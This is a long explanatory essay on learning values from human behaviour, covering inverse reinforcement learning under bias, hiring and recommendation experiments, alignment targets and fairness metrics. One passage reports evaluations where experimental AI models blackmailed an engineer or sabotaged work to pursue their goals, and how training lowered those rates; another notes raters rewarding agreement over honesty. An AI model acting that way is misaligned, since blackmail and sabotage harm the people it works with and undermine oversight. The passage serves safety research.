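Their two further assumptions would affect the interpretation of the manager's choices differently. Assuming that she is close to optimal rules out the readings on which she chooses perversely or follows a rule that ignores what she wants. But the reading closest to optimal is the first, on which she makes no errors and values hiring As. An algorithm that favored optimal planning would therefore tend to count a disavowed bias as a value.

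The assumption of known rewards could lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose a researcher pays the manager for each correct guess about which of two strangers scored higher on a skills test. If she wants the money, she has no reason to favour As. If she still overrates them by five points, the error is in her planner, and the same error could explain her hiring. If her guesses are fair, the five-point advantage she gives As in hiring looks more like something she wants. Both conclusions assume that she plans the same way in both tasks, but Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks. A manager might judge test scores fairly and still misjudge whom she could work with.

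### What a wrong model costs

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much a slightly wrong one distorts the results. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a method that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any departure from them. The random-error model is more robust, since it still identifies the best action in every situation as long as the person takes that action more often than any other.

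A less consistent manager who wants only merit might pick the better candidate 80% of the time when that candidate is an A, but 60% when it is a B. The random-error model will underestimate how much she cares about merit when the better candidate is a B, but it will still identify the better candidate. If her bias is strong enough to push the 60% below 50%, the model will imply that she wants the weaker A. When the two candidates are equal, the model will treat any departure from an even split as a preference.

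Skalse and Abate (2024) later found, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, that an arbitrarily small change in conduct can go with a very large error in the inferred reward. A slight mistake about how much a person discounts the future can have the same effect, although a mistake about β does no harm. These are worst cases, and the measure of error makes them look worse because it depends only on which options a person prefers, not on how strongly. A manager who picks As 50.1% of the time and one who picks them 49.9% of the time behave almost identically but count as having opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate also suggest that narrowing the range of possible reward functions in advance could avoid some of these results.

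*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the damage by assuming that people act on a reward function close to their true one. The manager with the five-point rule might fit this assumption, since she never gives up more than five points of merit on a hire. But she also rejects every B who is equal in merit to an A, so an error that sacrifices little merit can still be serious discrimination.

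In simulations, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that treating a systematically biased person as randomly mistaken could be worse than making no inference at all. But when the researchers modelled the bias correctly, they could learn more about what some biased agents wanted than about what perfectly rational ones wanted. For example, a short-sighted driver may change lanes or stay put depending on how much he cares about speed, while a driver who plans ahead would do the same thing however much he cares about it. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still gave better results than assuming random error. So a researcher who knew that the manager overrated As could learn a good deal from her decisions, but would have to find out about that bias from some other source.

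### Speech, regret and corrections

The manager herself is the obvious other source of evidence. She may say that race shouldn't matter, regret her record when she sees it, or reverse some of her decisions. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* lists direct and reliable statements of preference among the kinds of evidence that can distinguish cases a record of conduct cannot.

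Treating the manager's statements as reliable requires an assumption about her planner. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, her statements are part of the policy that the observer is trying to explain, because speaking is an action. A manager who wants As hired and also wants to keep her job would say the same things as one who wants only to hire on merit. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order, and that people fail to notice some of their own biases. Chan and colleagues similarly warn researchers who might ask people to report their reward functions that errors can affect the reports as well as the conduct.

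Regret raises the same problem. A manager may regret a decision because it was unfair or because somebody found out. If she reverses a decision after seeing her figures, an observer can treat the first decision as a mistake and the second as the considered one. But someone who thinks first impressions show what people really want could explain the same conduct by saying that she gave in to pressure the second time.

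Experience might also correct her without anyone's help. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to get what they want and whose average loss from mistakes shrinks toward zero. Watching such a person reveals the action she prefers in each situation, but in general nothing else about her preferences. A hiring manager gets too little feedback to learn this way, because she never sees how the rejected Bs would have done. A bias that lasts for years may therefore be an error she has had no chance to discover.

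One could also try to examine the process that produced a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet either because her cards suggest she will win and she wants the money, or because her opponent's confidence suggests she will lose and she wants to flatter him. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she expected to win or lose. But this works only if a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance, and a human brain has no such labels.

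People nevertheless judge one another's motives every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. They easily rule out the manager who plans perversely and the one who wants nothing. They help less in choosing between a manager who values hiring As and one who overrates them, since philosophers who know all the facts about such a person still disagree about whether her bias is part of her values.

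## Does data from careful choices carry less unwanted bias?

Many people assume that careful choices show what a person wants better than hurried ones do. A record of people's choices can't prove this, but if it is true, a developer could reduce a bias that people reject in themselves by selecting their careful decisions to train on. For instance, a recruiter's discussion of a shortlist might carry less of the bias she rejects than her first skim through 200 résumés.

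Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, turned this idea into a model and tested it with film recommendations and on Facebook.

### A model of hurried choice

Suppose a person looks through a list of items, such as posts or films, and decides whether to choose each one. Let *u* be the item's worth to her, and let *g* be 1 if it comes from a member of another group (the out-group) and 0 if it comes from her own. The chance that she chooses it is

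P(choose) = σ(*u*(1 − *b* × *g*)),

where σ turns any number into a probability, as in the formula for reward models. The bias, *b*, is larger when she chooses in a hurry.

If *u* is 1, she chooses an item from her own group 73% of the time. She chooses an equally good item from the out-group 71% of the time if she takes care (*b* = 0.1) and 65% of the time if she hurries (*b* = 0.4). An algorithm that treats her choices as her preferences will wrongly infer that she likes the out-group's items less, and the error will be larger if it learns from her hurried choices.

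The formula gives the wrong result for items that people usually pass over. When *u* is negative, *b* moves the product toward zero and makes the out-group's items more likely to be chosen. With *u* = −1.5 and *b* = 0.4, she would choose 18% of her own group's items and 29% of the out-group's. People in the film experiments chose fewer than one film in five, so the formula, taken literally, predicts the opposite of what the researchers expected. Replacing *u*(1 − *b* × *g*) with *u* − *b* × *g* would fix this. She would still choose 18% of her own group's items, but 17% of the out-group's when choosing carefully and 13% when in a hurry.

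### Choosing films against the clock

In the laboratory studies, participants chose four films from a list of 42 and were promised a link to watch one of them. Each film came with a real review and the name of a supposed recommender. The researchers randomly assigned these names, which signaled race and gender, as in a correspondence audit. They told some participants they had only five minutes and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They told the others they had an ample 15 minutes.

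The first study had 981 participants, roughly representative of Americans by race. Participants were more likely to choose a film if its recommender belonged to their own group, by 1.4 percentage points when unhurried and 3.1 points when hurried. If the theory is right, hurry should increase this gap. In the paper's regression, the gap was only 0.9 points without hurry and grew by 2.1 points with it. The standard error of that increase is 1.0, so it is only just statistically significant. The time pressure was also mild. Hurried participants took 3.8 minutes on average and the others took 5.7, so most people in both conditions probably had time left.

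The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on hurried choices and another on unhurried ones, and had both rank films for participants whose choices they had left out of the training data. The algorithm trained on hurried choices placed films from a participant's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, compared with about 1 place higher for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices.

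The second study, of 753 white men, fits the theory less well. The men favoured their own group by 0.8 points when unhurried and 0.5 points when hurried, and neither gap was statistically significant. Yet the algorithms trained on their choices favoured that group by 1.9 and 3.3 places.

The study counted a recommender as part of a participant's own group if the two shared either race or gender. For a white man, the out-group was therefore only women whose names did not sound white, and about 85% of the films these men saw counted as coming from their own group. With so few out-group films, the study could easily have missed a real effect of hurry. It also can't separate a preference for men from a preference for white people.

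### How a ranking enlarges a small gap

Two films with the same genre, rating and recommender can differ greatly in appeal, but an algorithm given only those three features has to score them the same. Averaging over the films' other features removes much of the variation between films, which makes the difference between groups more prominent.

Agan and colleagues simulated this with posts whose click rates depend on three things: a 1-point advantage for a person's own group, recorded features that vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and unrecorded features that vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a platform ranked the posts by their true click rates, a random post from the person's own group would beat a random out-group post 56% of the time, because the unrecorded features would mostly decide the order. If it ranked them by the best prediction from the recorded features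 and the group, the own-group post would win 76% of the time. In a list of 42 posts, half from each group, own-group posts would average about 2 places higher than out-group posts under the first ranking and about 11 places higher under the second.

Averaging can turn a slight preference into a large difference in rank. An algorithm that pools many users' choices may also apply the bias of some users to everyone.

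Agan and colleagues' claim that averaging makes human bias easier to detect is less clear. In their simulation, with 100 observations, the average p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce a gap, was 0.37 for the clicks and 0.08 for the algorithm's predictions. But the algorithm was a linear regression that included group membership, so its predictions had exactly the same average gap as the clicks. Only the scatter around the averages was smaller. With these settings, a test that ignores the error in training would report a significant gap in about 70% of large samples even if people had no bias.

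The results for the white men raise the same concern. Anyone who used these algorithms' rankings would see the favouritism, with more films from his own group near the top. But each algorithm learned from only about 260 men, and another 260 might have produced one with a different leaning. The reported standard errors appear to leave out this variation by treating the trained algorithms as fixed. Averaging also doesn't explain why the hurried men's smaller gap led to the larger difference in rank. Perhaps their choices followed genre and ratings less closely, which gave the name more influence on the ranking, or perhaps it was chance.

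A third study tested what happens when people choose from a biased ranking. Another 757 white men chose in a hurry from films listed either in random order or in an order set by the algorithm trained on the earlier group's hurried choices. The algorithm ranked films from a participant's own group 8.3 places higher, about the same effect as a film being in his favourite genre. The gap between choices of own-group and out-group films was 0.9 points with random order, which was not significant, and 3.6 points with the algorithm's order. Agan and colleagues call this a *double penalty*, since people see fewer of the out-group's films and may also be less likely to choose the ones they see.

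If a platform trains its next algorithm on those choices, the gap may grow again. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how such a feedback loop compounds small distortions. *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems* (Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas, 2018) used synthetic data to examine the loop's long-term effects. The film experiment covered only one cycle.

### Two rankings on Facebook

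In 2020 the researchers audited two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks posts, mostly from people the user already knows, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a separate survey of 300 people, respondents described adding a friend as more deliberate than reacting to a post on all nine measures, though the overall difference was a modest 0.22 standard deviations. If hurry increases bias, News Feed should favour a user's own group more than People You May Know does.

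In the United States, 662 users shared their screens on a video call and went through the first 60 posts in their feeds. They rated how much they wanted to see each post by a person, from 1 to 7, while an interviewer recorded the poster's apparent race. Of these users, 436 also went through 60 friend suggestions. The researchers recruited about 200 more users in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims.

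The table shows how many places higher the algorithms ranked a user's own group, after adjusting for the user's ratings. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| United States, by race | 1.19 (0.21) | −0.24 (0.22) |
| India, by religion | 1.11 (0.40) | 0.15 (0.35) |

When asked what they wanted, American users rated posts by people of their own race and of other races almost the same, but the feed somewhat favored posts by people of their own race. Those posts had about a 19% chance of appearing in the top ten, compared with 17% for other posts.

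The evidence of favouritism in News Feed is fairly robust. The favouritism remained when the researchers excluded posts by relatives, and when they reweighted the American sample to match the population. The evidence for a difference between the two algorithms is weaker. After reweighting, the estimate for People You May Know rose to 0.35 places, with a standard error of 0.45, and the difference between the algorithms was no longer clearly larger than chance could produce. The unweighted difference in India was also not clearly larger than chance could produce.

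Even a clear contrast between the algorithms would not show that hurry caused it, because they do different jobs and Facebook's inner workings are not public. News Feed can learn from a long history of contact between friends. If people have closer friendships within their own group, they may react more to those friends' posts, and the feed may then rank those posts higher even if people's snap decisions are unbiased. Excluding relatives only partly solves this problem.

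The ratings also measured different things. For friend suggestions, users rated how familiar each person was, not how much they wanted that person as a friend. People tend to know more members of their own group, so an algorithm that favoured familiar people could favour the user's own group and still look neutral after the adjustment.

### Polite answers and careful prejudice

Users might have rated out-group posts generously to avoid seeming prejudiced. Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study concerned race, and that none of the 50 they asked guessed its purpose. They add that faking equal preferences would require keeping a running tally over dozens of posts. But a user could rate each out-group post a little higher without keeping count. They also argue that politeness should have affected both algorithms' results in the same way. This is unconvincing because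 one set of ratings concerned familiarity, and people have less reason to be polite about whether they recognise someone.

A slow decision can also be prejudiced. In the model, *b* can be above zero for careful choices, and Agan and colleagues say they call considered choices "preferences" only for convenience. The manager who privately prefers white employees would discriminate just as much with an hour for each file, and might use the time to find more convincing justifications.

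Quick reactions are not always thoughtless, either. Psychologists often distinguish *model-free* evaluation, which repeats whatever worked before, from *model-based* evaluation, which works out the likely consequences. Melnikoff (2025) found that model-based evaluation, which psychologists have tended to associate with deliberation, also contributes substantially to automatic evaluations. A developer who discarded all quick decisions could lose some good judgment along with the bias.

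The research is also at an early stage. EconPapers, an index of economics research, still listed Agan and colleagues' paper as a working paper in April 2026. A trial registration with the same title, *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), describes two new film experiments planned with 1,600 white men each, but contains no results. Hurried participants will get five minutes in one experiment and one minute in the other, because the researchers do not know how much time pressure it takes to make people choose automatically.

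The main outcome changed during the planned week of fieldwork. In the version Agan registered on 11 July 2025, the outcome was whether hurry increased favouritism toward a participant's own group. By 18 July, it was the effect of the recommender's "race and/or gender". The new wording could let the researchers separate the two kinds of bias, but it also gives them more ways to find a significant result.

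### Working back from a choice to a state of mind

If careful decisions are less biased but not unbiased, training on them will not remove the bias. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that developers should instead model how a state of mind produces behaviour, then work backwards from the behaviour to the state of mind. They compare behaviour to sonar. A submarine's crew can turn the time a sound takes to return into a distance only because physics explains how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound.

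Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues apply the same argument to experts. An algorithm trained on radiologists' reports predicts what a radiologist will say about an X-ray, including what she says when she is tired. Some research suggests that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift, but they know of no medical algorithm that accounts for this. An employer could record how many files a recruiter had already read that day and how long she spent on each, and check whether her decisions about similar applicants varied with either.

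To estimate how bias changes with care, a developer can compare behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. For example, a video platform might record whether people let a video play, which takes little thought, and whether they comment on it, which takes more. If people's comments favour their own group less than their viewing does, the developer can use the difference to estimate how bias falls as care increases.

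It is difficult to extend that estimate to a fully careful choice, which may not appear in the data. Suppose a scale of automaticity runs from 0 to 1, and the hurried film choices, with their gap of 3.1 points, are at 1. If the unhurried choices, with a gap of 1.4, are at 0.5, a straight line gives a gap of −0.3 at zero, a slight preference for the out-group. If the unhurried choices are at 0.2 instead, the line gives 1.0, so about a third of the hurried gap would remain after full deliberation. The true relationship may not be a straight line. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues say that psychology usually predicts the direction of such effects but not their size, and that the formal methods needed don't yet exist. They think an imperfect correction could still help.

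An employer that compared quick screening decisions with later panel decisions would also have to account for how the screeners selected candidates. If they had held one group to a higher standard, the candidates from that group who reached the panel would probably be stronger on average, so a fair panel might appear to favour that group.

Another approach is to ask people what they want. A platform could survey a small sample of users, find the kinds of content where their clicks differ from their answers, and adjust its rankings for everyone. Agan and colleagues point out that this would work even if the platform didn't record group membership, as long as its other data reveals enough about the groups for the algorithm to be biased. However, the method assumes that the survey answers are unbiased, so it would treat the lying manager's answers as true.

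## Should a system learn from what people do or from what they profess?

A platform that adjusts its rankings to match users' survey answers gives more weight to what people say than to what they do. The developer of a hiring tool also has to choose between the two.

Suppose a hypothetical firm's stated policy is to hire on merit alone. Its managers score applicants out of 100 and, on average, give women 4 points less than equally qualified men. Half the managers also deduct 6 points for two years out of work, while the rest deduct nothing. A model that is given each applicant's sex and trained to predict the scores will deduct 4 points for being a woman and 3 for the career gap. The first deduction conflicts with the firm's policy, while the second is an average across managers who all accept the policy but disagree about what it means.

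### The case against copying conduct

*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) distinguishes two ways of giving a machine values. With *mimetic* alignment, the machine imitates what people do or say. *Anchored* alignment ties its behaviour to something that matters for its own sake, such as honesty or fairness. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while one anchored to honesty would be honest except in a few well-known cases, such as when lying to a would-be murderer.

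Kim and colleagues' main objection to imitation is that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what someone ought to do. The firm's managers score women lower, but it doesn't follow that a model should. They agree that adding the premise that machines ought to have our values would make the argument valid, but they reject that premise. Most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would do harm. People also don't want to have all the values they observe in others.

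A developer can make imitation safer by choosing whom the system imitates. Kim and colleagues describe an intelligent wheelchair that learned to keep right by observing pedestrians. They suggest that it might have become a "demon wheelchair" that jostled people if it had learned on a crowded New York street. The firm could similarly train its model only on managers who score men and women alike. But it would already be using a norm of equal treatment to pick those managers, so the norm would not come from their conduct.

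In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) also concludes that AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices. One of his reasons is that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Women who expect the firm to reject them may apply only for junior posts, and a model trained on their applications could learn that they don't want senior ones. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal in their choices are not a sufficient guide.

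Copying also turns a varying bias into a uniform one. Suppose the firm interviews everyone who scores at least 70, and half the managers take 8 points off women's scores while the rest take off none, which gives the average of 4. A woman who deserves 73 and has no career gap would get an interview from half the managers, but never under the model. A woman who deserves 75 is better off under the model, because she always gets an interview, so copying need not increase the total number of women the firm turns away. But women who deserve between 70 and 73 now have no chance, however often they apply. The bias is also less likely to fade on its own, because managers can change their minds or leave, while the model keeps making the deduction until someone retrains it, perhaps on decisions it helped to make.

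### Aspirations with a floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers should train AI toward what people aspire to, not the preferences their behavior reveals. For example, users say they value honesty in an AI system but reward agreement when they rate its answers. Kazeev and Phan also argue against giving every group a system that reflects its own typical views, because this would offer a choice of biases without removing bias.

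They propose a fixed floor of four goals: competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence means solving the user's actual problem, and a system should do this as well as it can within the limits set by the other three goals. It may not break a limit to get a better result, so it may not lie even when a lie would benefit the user. If no permitted answer exists, the system can refuse. Above the floor, it can adapt to local customs and to disagreements that no external benchmark settles.

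People's conduct can differ a great deal from the beliefs they profess. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF figures showing that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while only about 30% of adults believe that physical punishment is necessary. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a single lapse by one adult may be enough to include a child in the first. Still, a system that learned from parents' conduct would probably classify more violence as acceptable than one that learned from their beliefs.

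Some of their other evidence is weaker. In a survey they cite, roughly nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said getting a job through personal connections was common. Kazeev and Phan list this under values that majorities hold, but people can report that a practice is common and still hate it.

The floor also offers less protection against discrimination than it seems to, because fairness isn't one of the four goals. The firm's system could not favour men if doing so were illegal or led to worse hires, and it could not tell a rejected woman that she had lost on merit. But suppose a country allowed sex discrimination and women there took more time off for their families, as Lowry and Macpherson believed women doctors were likely to. A firm that wanted uninterrupted service could then openly favour men without breaching any of the limits. Kazeev and Phan say that their commitments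 keep AI from endorsing caste segregation, but also that views about gender roles have no external benchmark. They define lawfulness as the predictable and impersonal application of rules, which doesn't guarantee that the rules are just.

### The case against following professions

People can easily profess a norm without following it. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit, the racial gap was no smaller at employers that advertised equal opportunity. People also tend to profess what others respect, so a system trained on their statements may learn what they think they are supposed to say. Kim and colleagues count survey answers and statements of value as material for mimetic alignment, since something isn't right just because people say it or do it.

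People can behave better than their stated beliefs. A manager may say, and believe, that mothers of young children should stay at home. But when he reads applications, he recognizes good engineers and calls back mothers as often as anyone else. A system that followed his stated belief would reject mothers he would have called back. Institutions can also formally adopt bad norms. Kim and colleagues give the example of Pennsylvania's constitutional convention, which voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

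Professed norms can conflict, too. A firm that promises both to hire on merit alone and to help parents return to work may have to choose between a returning parent and a slightly stronger candidate.

What people do also reflects knowledge they can't put into words. An experienced recruiter may recognise good work in a portfolio without being able to say what makes it good. Kim and colleagues mention places where drivers may push into moving traffic without waiting for an opening, because other drivers expect it and make room. A newcomer would learn when this is acceptable by watching the traffic.

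Kim and colleagues favour anchored alignment, including a *hybrid* version in which conduct and opinion supply facts and an ethical principle determines what follows from them. One of their principles is that a person's reasons for acting must still hold if everyone with the same reasons does the same. A man who steals a watch because he can get away with it fails this test, since if everyone did so, shops would tighten security and he no longer could. The test is less useful for career gaps. An employer who deducts points for a gap because he wants recent experience could still do so if every employer did the same. Their other two principles concern autonomy and total welfare, but applying them would require evidence about how the deduction affects applicants and firms.

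### Six possible targets

Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system could follow. His definitions mostly concern one person and one system, so applying them to a firm also requires deciding whose wishes count as the firm's.

| The system follows | Points off for being a woman | Points off for a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, taken literally | None, if the instruction is to hire on merit | The instruction doesn't cover this |
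| The intentions behind the instructions | None, if managers sincerely intend to hire on merit | Managers intend different things |
| Preferences revealed by conduct | 4 | 3, the average |
| The preferences managers would have if rational and informed | None, if they would reject the deduction on seeing the figures | Managers might agree more, but need not |
| Interests, meaning what is objectively best for the firm | None, if the deduction costs it good staff | Depends on how well people with gaps do the job |
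| Values, meaning what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | None, if the definition includes equal treatment | Depends on whose definition it is |

A system that learns revealed preferences also can't tell from conduct alone which of a person's choices were mistakes. Informed preferences avoid some mistakes, but Gabriel points out that a person can be fully informed and still want to harm others. He prefers values, because moral principles can combine the other targets. For example, a system could follow its user's directions unless they would harm someone else. This leaves open who chooses the principles. Gabriel thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, a task that doesn't require identifying the true moral theory.

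*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to put into practice. It defines values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely a means to something else. This definition helps to interpret the managers' disagreement. A manager who takes off points for a gap because she thinks skills get rusty is treating the gap as a sign of lower skill, so she should change her mind about an applicant who does well on a skills test. A manager who thinks that unbroken service deserves a reward in itself is expressing a value, so the test result wouldn't matter to him.

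### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats preferences as evidence about people's values, not as the target of alignment. Raters who compare an assistant's answers are usually judging which is better by some standard, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than reporting what they would like for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a system should follow the standards appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For a hiring tool, managers, staff and applicants would have to agree on what a good recruiter does.

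They don't think everyone's judgment must count equally. If most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, averaging their judgments will produce a system that does harm. Developers could instead give more weight to the judgments of the people the harm affects most, partly because those people tend to know more about it. In the firm's case, that would include people who have taken time off work to raise children.

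When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms they would hypothetically agree to. They also say that each party can use its own system if this places little burden on others. That wouldn't suit the firm, since each manager's rule affects applicants who had no part in choosing it. A hypothetical agreement is easier to imagine if all the managers care only about present skill, because a skills test would give them all what they want. Kazeev and Phan object that negotiators with bad values may agree on a bad norm. This is a real risk if all the negotiators are managers who have never taken a career break.

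### Asking people to reflect on their record

The firm could also show each manager how she had scored equally qualified men and women and how many points she had taken off for gaps, then ask which of these figures she stands by. A sincere manager who hadn't known that she scored women lower would presumably disown those scores, but she might stand by taking 6 points off for a gap. Managers might also revise what they profess after seeing their figures. The manager who says that mothers should stay at home, for example, might realise from his record that he no longer believes it.

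This gives the firm better evidence than what managers do or what they profess alone, but it depends on managers answering honestly. The lying manager would also say she rejects her bias, and the informed manager said she rejected hers but changed nothing. The firm might get a more accurate response if, as in the Airbnb experiments, it first showed managers the figures without saying whose they were.

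Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss using AI to predict what people would want if they knew more or thought harder. They warn that people sometimes change their minds for reasons unrelated to better information. If managers come to endorse the deduction for gaps because the firm promotes people who apply it, their new view is no better informed than the old one, and it is unclear which a system should follow.

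### Training on written principles

Developers can train a model on descriptions of how people or machines ought to behave. In an early example, *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. They collected 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, and used half for training and half for testing. Their best model classified the behaviour correctly 91% of the time, up from 61% before it had trained on the comic. Human participants matched the comic's labels only 82% of the time. These scores measure agreement with one magazine's idea of good manners, so they don't show that the model was better than people at telling right from wrong. Frazier and colleagues also tested the model on plots from a book published in 1928, but first removed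 many that were overtly racist or misogynistic, so they still had to decide which professed norms to leave out.

Anthropic now trains its assistant, Claude, using a document it calls a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) details the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Anthropic says the document directly shapes that behaviour, but acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it.

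Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe part of the training in *Teaching Claude Why*. They first train a model on artificial documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. They then train it on conversations, including some in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. For these conversations, Claude drafts an answer and then rewrites it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward good behaviour.

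They tested experimental models in fictional situations where an AI could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples more often included ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. The advice conversations reduced it to about 1%, although in those the user faced the dilemma, not the AI. Without Claude's final rewriting, the rate was 19%. In another test, the constitution documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

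These results are good evidence that teaching a model principles can change its behaviour in situations the training doesn't describe, but weaker evidence that the behaviour follows one particular text. Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories portraying AI as kind and ethical might have worked as well, and rewriting an answer to fit the constitution may also improve it in other ways. The developer tested its own models, and the tests concerned blackmail and sabotage. Almost everyone rejects blackmail, so the tests give little evidence of how a model would apply a principle whose meaning people dispute.

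*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that its stated rules and its behaviour agree. The researchers asked a model how it handled a category of request, then rewarded it when its answer matched its behaviour. Consistency also improved for categories and principles left out of training. But the researchers could increase consistency by changing the behaviour, the stated rule or both, so by that measure a firm that favours men could become perfectly consistent by announcing that it does.

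A written principle also has to be specific enough to decide cases. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) argues that a general instruction, such as to be helpful and honest, doesn't tell a model how to classify borderline material. Its document for identifying harassment has more than 300 lines, and the writers kept each rule because some borderline case would be undecided without it. But *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports earlier research which found that human and AI annotators still had significant discretion when they followed a detailed specification.

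### Merit and career gaps

The policy "use the stated norm" resolves the firm's first conflict. None of the firm's managers claims that being a man is a merit, so a system that follows the policy should not mark anyone down for being a woman, whatever the records contain.

It doesn't settle the second conflict, because both groups of managers are trying to hire on merit. One group thinks recent experience is part of merit, while the other thinks only present ability counts. If the developer gives a system only the word "merit", the system will still treat gaps in some way. It might rely on associations from its training text, or on the average of 3 points in the firm's records, a rule that no manager supports.

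The model may not even learn that average from the records. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women apply, and that 30% of the women and 10% of the men have a two-year gap. Women then make up 75% of the applicants with a gap and about 44% of those without one. If the developer removes sex from the data, the model will treat a gap partly as a sign that the applicant is a woman and deduct another 1.25 points for it, or 4.25 in all.

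Better performance data could narrow the disagreement. If people with gaps did the job as well as anyone else, managers who expected rusty skills would have no reason to take off points. But the firm has results only for the people it hired, who are a selected group. Other managers may think that nobody should lose a job for having raised a child, even if returning parents take a few months to catch up, and performance data can't show whether those managers are right.

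Someone at the firm therefore has to write a rule about gaps. Even with no penalty for being a woman, deducting 6 points for a gap would lower women's scores by an average of 1.2 points more than men's, and deducting 3 would lower them by 0.6 points more. Whether either rule would be legal is a separate question. Replacing the deduction with a skills test could satisfy every manager who cares only about ability, but the firm would still have to overrule anyone who wants to reward unbroken service.

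## What does it take to correct a model toward a stated norm?

Once the firm has written its rule, it still has to build a model that follows it from training data made up only of scores that broke it. To do that, the firm must state the norm precisely enough to test, specify how the recorded scores differ from the ones it wanted, choose a correction method that suits that difference, and check the result against something other than the recorded scores.

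### Making the norm exact

"Treat applicants equally" could mean at least four things that a developer can measure:

- *Demographic parity*: the model selects the same share of each group.
- *Equal opportunity*: among applicants who would do the job well, the model selects the same share of each group. *Equalised odds* adds the same requirement for applicants who would do it badly.
- *Calibration*: a score means the same thing in every group. If the model gives some applicants an 80% chance of success, about 80% of them succeed, whichever group they belong to.
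- No effect of a swapped signal: an applicant's score stays the same when only the name, or another sign of group membership, changes.

These can conflict. Suppose a firm uses a tool that gives each applicant either a high score, meaning an 80% chance of doing the job well, or a low score, meaning a 20% chance, and that these probabilities are accurate for both groups. Among 100 applicants from group A, 50 would do the job well and 50 have high scores. Among 100 from group B, 35 would do the job well and 25 have high scores. The firm interviews every group A applicant with a high score and considers three policies for group B. If a policy requires interviewing more group B applicants than have high scores, the firm picks the rest at random from those with low scores.

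| | Group A | B, same cut-off | B, demographic parity | B, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number interviewed | 50 | 25 | 50 | 65 |
| Share of interviewees who are suited | 80% | 80% | 50% | 43% |
| Share of suited applicants interviewed | 80% | 57% | 71% | 80% |
| Share of unsuited applicants interviewed | 20% | 8% | 38% | 57% |

With the same cut-off, a suited B is less likely to get an interview than a suited A. To equalise their chances, the firm has to interview 40 low-scoring Bs, only eight of whom are suited. An unsuited B is then almost three times as likely as an unsuited A to get an interview. Under both repairs, the firm also interviews some low-scoring Bs but no low-scoring As, so changing such an applicant's group from B to A would change the result.

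*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that part of this conflict is unavoidable. It considers three conditions, which are calibration in each group, the same average score for suited applicants in both groups, and the same average score for unsuited applicants in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have the same *base rate*, here the share of suited applicants, or if prediction is perfect. In the example, suited As score 68% on average and suited Bs score 54%. Even approximately, the three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

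Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula for yes-or-no predictions:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here *p* is the base rate, PPV is the share of people the tool flags who have the predicted outcome, FPR is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags, and FNR is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't also have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

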